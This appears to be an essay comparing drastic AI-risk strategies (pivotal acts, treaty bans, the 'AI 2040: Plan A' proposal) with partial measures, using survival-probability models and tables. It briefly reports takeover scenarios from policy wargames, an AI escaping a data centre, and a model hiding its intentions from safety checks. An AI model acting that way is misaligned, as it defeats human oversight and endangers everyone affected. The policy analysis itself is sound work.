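Yudkowsky stresses how dangerous an AI able to prevent all other AGI would be. In a passage of *AGI Ruin* quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he writes that nothing with that ability is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". Andrew Critch, the AI safety researcher who wrote the later essay, agrees and concludes that no single group should try to build one. He would rather reach the same outcome through a process involving many institutions, because a single laboratory's plan to prevent all other AGI would create dangerous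 relations between laboratories and armed forces. A government that learned of such a plan would have an obvious reason to seize or attack the project. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch adds that the idea harms the institutions that adopt it, though he thinks the successful AI companies have not adopted it.

Some objections to decisive acts are weaker than Critch's. In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a defender of the idea considers the objections that a single act never resolves a complex situation and that nobody has carried out a pivotal act before. The defender replies that we can't use such rules of thumb to determine whether AI is an exception. That's fair, but it shows only that a decisive act could work, not that one is likely to, and it doesn't answer Critch's point about how others would react.

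The race between exit and catastrophe gives a condition for trying. Suppose an attempt ends the danger with probability s, causes a catastrophe with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing. Success adds h/(g + h) to the chance of survival, and catastrophe takes away g/(g + h). The attempt therefore improves the odds only if

s/c > g/h

If humanity is as likely as not to survive without it, an attempt to end the danger outright is worth making only if it is more likely to succeed than to cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts the odds at ten to one against survival could accept an attempt that was nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. Someone who puts them at ten to one in favour should accept only an attempt that was more than ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. Much of the dispute about drastic action may come from these different estimates.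 This reasoning assumes that rivals do not react to the plan. If they hear of it and hurry, the risk rises before anyone has acted.

### Whether survival needs every condition or any one of several

Pessimists often describe survival as a list of things that must all go right. Someone has to solve alignment, the leading company has to use the solution, its rivals have to use it too, nobody can steal an unsafe model, and all this has to happen in time. If each of the five conditions has an independent 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival is about 3 percent. A measure that raises one condition's chance to 80 percent raises the chance of survival only to 5 percent, so a halt that makes most of the list unnecessary looks far more attractive.

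*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* finds similar reasoning in earlier work by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, two of the treaty's drafters. They compared four possible futures and preferred one in which governments first build an "off switch" for AI and then halt its development. As the essay interprets their work, that future depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

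The treaty also depends on several things going right. The United States and China must agree, inspectors must find the chips, governments must hold back research on algorithms, other countries must join or be stopped, and the arrangement must last, possibly for decades. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the treaty would have about a one-in-three chance of working. Its own drafters say the political will doesn't yet exist.

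Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the opening list is wrong. Replying to Yudkowsky in *Success without dignity*, he argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities working on the problem hardly grow. Since he doesn't expect failure by default, he sees no need for a plan in which everything must succeed. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* offers four kinds of work instead: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. He believes any of them can improve the odds, though he concedes that many of his readers think the careful AI projects do more harm than good.

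Partial measures look much better if any one of several routes to safety is enough. With five independent routes that each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of survival is 41 percent. Raising one route to 30 percent increases the chance of survival to 54 percent, a gain of 13 points, compared with 2 points for a larger improvement to one condition on the pessimist's list.

Neither picture is complete. The four survival stories told by Cappelen and colleagues are alternatives, but each route to safety has its own conditions, and a ban or reliable oversight would each need many things to go right. Partial measures that serve several routes are therefore the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which picture is closer to the truth. Better security against theft, for example, makes a careful company safer and makes a national pause last longer.

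### The S-shaped curve

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an invented conversation that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, offers another argument against small steps. One speaker has invested in a company that will send out drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and the head of the company isn't worried about people tricking the drones into giving money away. The other speaker, a security expert, puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0 percent. The expert says that if a project already had a 15 percent chance, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30 or 80 percent.

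The argument depends on the assumption that useful work multiplies the odds of success by some factor. The probability of success then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near certainty.

| Chance of survival now | After the odds double once | After they double three times | Doublings needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0008% | 20 |
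| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 10 |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 6.6 |
| 9% | 17% | 44% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 0 |

The race between exit and catastrophe also produces an S-curve, because halving the hazard doubles the odds of survival, whatever they were before. The S-curve and the increasing returns to cutting the hazard are therefore two descriptions of the same fact, so the S-curve shouldn't count as a second argument for an all-or-nothing strategy.

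Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the curve in 2022. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises his view as being that humanity is very likely doomed and should respond by maximising the log-odds of survival. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so each doubling of the odds adds the same amount. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 percent therefore counts for almost exactly as much as moving from 50 to 67. Ten groups who each doubled the odds would together turn a 0.1 percent chance into a roughly even one, though each group working alone would seem to have achieved nothing. Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, but his measure gives credit for incremental work.

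The 2022 essay accepts the goal of maximising log-odds but criticises Yudkowsky's slogan for it, "dying with dignity", as depressing and unlikely to help anyone succeed. It recommends the card-game saying "play to your outs", which means playing for the cards that could still win the game. This may be better for morale, but it brings back the temptation to gamble. A player should stake everything on one card if it is the only one that can still win, but not if there are several, and people who have decided that only one plan can work may stop looking for others.

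Using log-odds doesn't change which of two options is better from the same starting point, because the option with the higher chance of survival always has the higher log-odds. But averaging log-odds over the outcomes of a gamble can be misleading. Certain survival has infinite log-odds, so any chance of it, however tiny, would seem better than every partial measure combined. Calculating the overall chance of survival first and then converting it to log-odds avoids this error. The estimates should also be consistent with each other. If a permanent ban has a 5 percent chance of being adopted and would work, the chance of survival can't be 0.1 percent.

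### Weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely large one

Suppose that, in the base case, the same effort could go into either of two campaigns. One has a 60 percent chance of permanently halving the hazard, and success would add 16.7 points. The other has a 5 percent chance of ending the danger, and success would add 50 points.

- The partial measure adds 0.60 × 16.7, or 10 points.
- The full measure adds 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 points.

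Trying to end the danger and trying to halve it are equally good options when the chance of ending it is one third of the chance of halving it. For example, if a partial measure has a 60 percent chance of halving the danger, a strategy to end it would need a 20 percent chance of success to be as good.

That ratio depends on how soon some other exit is likely to arrive.

| Exit rate (hazard 2% a year) | 60% chance of halving the hazard | 5% chance of ending it | Chance of ending it needed for a tie |
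|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 2.6 points | 0.5 points | 29% |
| 2% a year | 10 points | 2.5 points | 20% |
| 2% a year, but only an even chance that an exit exists | 5 points | 3.8 points | 6.7% |
| 0.2% a year | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 5% |
| 0.02% a year | 0.6 points | 5 points | 0.6% |
| No other exit | 0 | 5 points | Any chance at all |

With these chances of success, the two campaigns are equally good when the exit rate is a tenth of the hazard, an average wait of 500 years for an exit. At lower exit rates, the order reverses. Two people can therefore agree on each campaign's chances of success and still support different campaigns, if one expects alignment research to succeed within a century and the other thinks alignment is impossible.

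The reversal in the bottom row has limited importance because it concerns survival for all time, and the partial measure does better over any period people usually plan for. Over 100 years, the partial measure adds 14 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with about 4 for the full measure. The full measure does better only after about 240 years.

The bottom row also represents the campaign for a ban as a single attempt. If governments could adopt a ban in any year, the ban is an exit, and people have to survive long enough to adopt it. Suppose a permanent ban has a 1 percent chance of adoption each year and nothing else can end the danger. Halving a 2 percent annual hazard then raises the chance of living to see the ban from 33 to 50 percent. Preferring the all-or-nothing campaign on these numbers requires believing both that no other exit is likely and that the opportunity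 for a ban will soon be gone.

Scher and colleagues believe something close to this. They warn that delay may make a halt impossible to verify, because chips will spread, supply chains will have fewer bottlenecks, and AI may begin to improve itself quickly. A full measure that is possible only for a limited time deserves effort now, even if its chance of success is modest. The same reasoning applies to partial measures that help keep a halt possible, such as recording where the chips are.

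### What the estimates for Plan A imply

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the best-known plan between these two extremes, would have the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses its odds in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. The plan's authors roughly estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. If it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but still considers the alternatives worse.

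The plan's value depends on the risk without it. Kokotajlo says only that a loss of control is more likely than not under a race. If that risk is 75 percent, as in his group's illustration of a full-speed takeoff, carrying out the plan lowers it by 60 percentage points. A 5 to 20 percent chance of carrying it out therefore lowers the expected risk by 3 to 12 points. If the risk without the plan is 50 percent, the reduction is about 2 to 7 points.

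In the group's illustration, a risk cap lowers the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. On these numbers, the cap would match Plan A if governments had between a 9 and a 34 percent chance of adopting it and running it well. The comparison favors the cap, because its 40 percent covers only the takeoff to AI that beats top human experts, while Plan A continues to superintelligence. Even so, it suggests that a large domestic measure could be worth as much as a treaty even if it were not much more likely to happen.

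The 15 percent figure applies to a world in which two rival governments have agreed to restrain themselves. That world would probably be safer than ours even without the plan, so part of the apparent benefit comes from the political conditions that make an agreement possible. The estimates also change over time. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already revised his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

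Scher and colleagues could not accept Plan A by their own standard, since 15 percent is more than the 10 percent they call unacceptable. Kokotajlo's main objection to a complete shutdown is that it probably wouldn't last, and development would then resume at full speed. He also worries that a secret project would eventually overtake everyone else during a shutdown, whereas under Plan A the open projects can move fast enough to stay ahead. He would consider changing sides if convinced that governments can keep such deals for decades. He and the treaty's drafters disagree mostly about how likely such a deal is to collapse in any given year, and both are guessing at that number.

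### What a failed agreement leaves behind

An attempt to end the danger outright can also make things worse if it fails. A critic quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that Plan A could do this by building up computing power. Without the plan, a shortage of chips might have kept progress slow, with a 10 percent risk of extinction. If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the result, in the critic's view, could be an explosive takeoff that would never otherwise have happened. The reply in the same post is that speed may matter less than how well people understand alignment by then.

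Kokotajlo answers that the countries in the deal would destroy each other's new chips if it broke down. But he concedes that they might not dare. By then much of the economy would depend on those chips, and a new US president might announce that American companies had found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments, half convinced, might decide that the danger wasn't great enough to justify wrecking their own economies. He would also be happy with a version of the plan that banned new data centres and let algorithms improve, which would leave fewer chips to fuel rapid AI progress if the deal broke down.

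Kokotajlo's group has tried out some of these situations in exercises where people play the governments, the companies and the AI systems. About ten of roughly 100 exercises began with a US–Chinese understanding to slow down, and these went much better on average, though some still ended badly. In a cruder version of the slowdown, the governments restricted computing power without looking at what companies used it for. After several years, researchers had learned little about alignment because few people could work with the AI systems. A new administration then ended the slowdown, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this sort of outcome happening about twice.

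Games like these show what informed people find plausible, which is weak evidence of what governments would do. But the result is consistent with the earlier calculation for a pause that stops research.

### Whether small measures create false confidence

In MIRI's conversation about the drone company, the head of the company has already told the investors how concerned he is and mentioned long talks about safety over lunch. The investors consider asking for an adviser on robustness. None of this makes the drones more secure, but it would let the investors feel that they had dealt with the problem. The expert insists that engineers can't add security to a finished product.

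The same mistake is easy to make in AI policy. A company could point to the White House accord's four layers of control while developing AI as fast as before. Even a measure that does lower the hazard can cause harm if it makes people relax. Halving the hazard does not improve the chance of reaching an exit before a catastrophe if people, feeling safer, also work towards the exit half as fast. A measure that merely looks protective is worse, because people relax even though the hazard has not fallen.

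Full measures can create false confidence as well. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI, most likely in the early years, when they have had little time to learn. When 80,000 Hours presses him on this, he replies that the problem comes with building superintelligence at all, and that people who fear it most should support a shutdown. A shutdown that lasts until experts agree that alignment is solved would give them more time to find out whether it is, but they could still be wrong.

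### When partial measures use up political will

The strongest practical objection to partial measures is that politicians will pass one and consider the matter closed. The base case shows how large this effect would have to be for the objection to hold.

Let e be the chance that a campaign for the full measure alone succeeds. That campaign is worth 50 × e points. Now add the partial measure, with its 60 percent chance of halving the hazard, and suppose this changes the chance of the full measure to e′. When the full measure fails, the partial one is still worth 10 points on average, so the two together are worth

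50 × e′ + 10 × (1 - e′) = 10 + 40 × e′

Adding the partial measure helps as long as this is more than 50 × e.

| Chance of the full measure on its own | Lowest chance at which adding the partial measure still helps |
|---|---|
| 5% | Helps even if the chance falls to zero |
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 75% |

Optimists about a ban should worry about crowding out far more than pessimists should. If a ban has only a 5 percent chance, a partial measure is worth having even if it eliminates that chance. At 80 percent, the partial measure becomes a mistake once it lowers the chance of a ban by just over five percentage points. Many people who want a ban also think it unlikely, so in the base case they have little reason to oppose smaller steps on these grounds.

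The case against partial measures is stronger if only a ban can end the danger. A partial measure then helps only by keeping people alive until a ban is adopted. If that could happen in any year, a measure that halves the yearly risk of catastrophe is worthwhile unless it also cuts the yearly chance of a ban by more than half.

Political will may not be a limited supply that people can use up, though the arguments above assume it is. In several of the AI Futures Project's exercises, leaders let AI development get nearly out of control, then reversed course after a single incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre. In about four exercises, this led to an international agreement to shut down most data centres and start again slowly. Kokotajlo says that people in Washington are good judges of what is politically possible today but poor judges of what will be possible after AI has changed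 things. If an accident suddenly creates support for a halt, already having a workable plan and the means to enforce it will matter more than earlier compromises.

### When partial measures prepare the way

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, describe it as an end goal and include a staged plan that builds up to it from present conditions. People who think partial measures alone wouldn't be enough can therefore still favor reaching a full solution in stages.

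Kokotajlo has moved in the same direction. He now wishes Plan A had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, because a country that has already restricted its own companies is easier to take seriously. Starting early also guards against AI automating its own research during the negotiations. His first steps include limiting the share of compute that goes to research, tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and hiring experts who can judge safety evidence for the government. He also wants the government to either enforce its export controls on chips or repeal them.

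Some of these steps would put in place monitoring that a treaty needs. An auditor checking that a company spends only 15 percent of its compute on capability research has to know what every chip is doing, and so does an inspector enforcing a halt. A company's voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model for research would give an inspector much less to build on. His group estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Equipment to verify their use would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

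Partial limits have sometimes led to a complete ban, but not always. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and three years later they agreed to end it. The first treaty had created a system for reviewing the science and tightening the limits, and industry was finding substitutes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961, and two years later the three countries agreed to test only underground. This removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and underground tests continued for decades. A treaty banning all tests was not ready until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

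The partial test ban may have satisfied the demand for a complete one, or a complete one may have been impossible in 1963 because nobody could reliably detect small underground explosions. If the second explanation is right, better verification would have done more to bring about a full ban than refusing a partial one. AI is more like nuclear testing than like ozone-depleting chemicals, because rivals fear each other's progress and a more capable model has no obvious substitute. Two cases can't show how often compromise leads to stronger measures, but they suggest improving verification from the start and designing the first rule so that it can be tightened without a new treaty.

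### A pause that never ends

A partial measure can also turn into a full one without anyone deciding that it should. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its older nuclear reactors for three months. None went back into service, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. In the United States, building reactors remained legal, but rising regulatory costs helped keep nuclear capacity roughly flat for decades. Other pauses did end, including the 1970s pause on recombinant DNA research.

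An AI pause might well be a partial measure. If companies had to prove that a new model was safe before resuming, they might never manage it, because the model could be hiding its intentions. As overhang grew, another year of delay would also look safer than restarting.

A ten-year pause that stops all research adds nothing to the chance of survival in the base case. If the pause has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent and removing the hazard for good, it adds 5 percentage points. That possibility is a hidden benefit for someone who wants the danger to end, but it is a serious drawback for someone who hopes that aligned superintelligence will cure ageing, and a reason for them to resist even a short pause.

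A very long pause would also become harder to enforce. Suppose that a forbidden training run costs $1 million and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. After 25 years the run would cost about $1,000, and inspectors who once watched a few hundred data centres would have to watch ordinary offices and homes. Better algorithms would make this happen sooner. In its first decades, a pause would not require a worldwide police state, because a small number of factories make the chips and a ban would drive money and talent out of the field. But some critics conclude that an indefinite pause would require one, and that risk grows with every year the pause lasts.

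Governments could decide beforehand what evidence would allow development to resume, which would reduce the risk of both drifting into a permanent ban and ending a pause too early. Scher and colleagues outline conditions for lifting the treaty but leave the exact terms open. A usable version would have to specify which alignment problems researchers must solve, on which models, and who decides whether they have succeeded.
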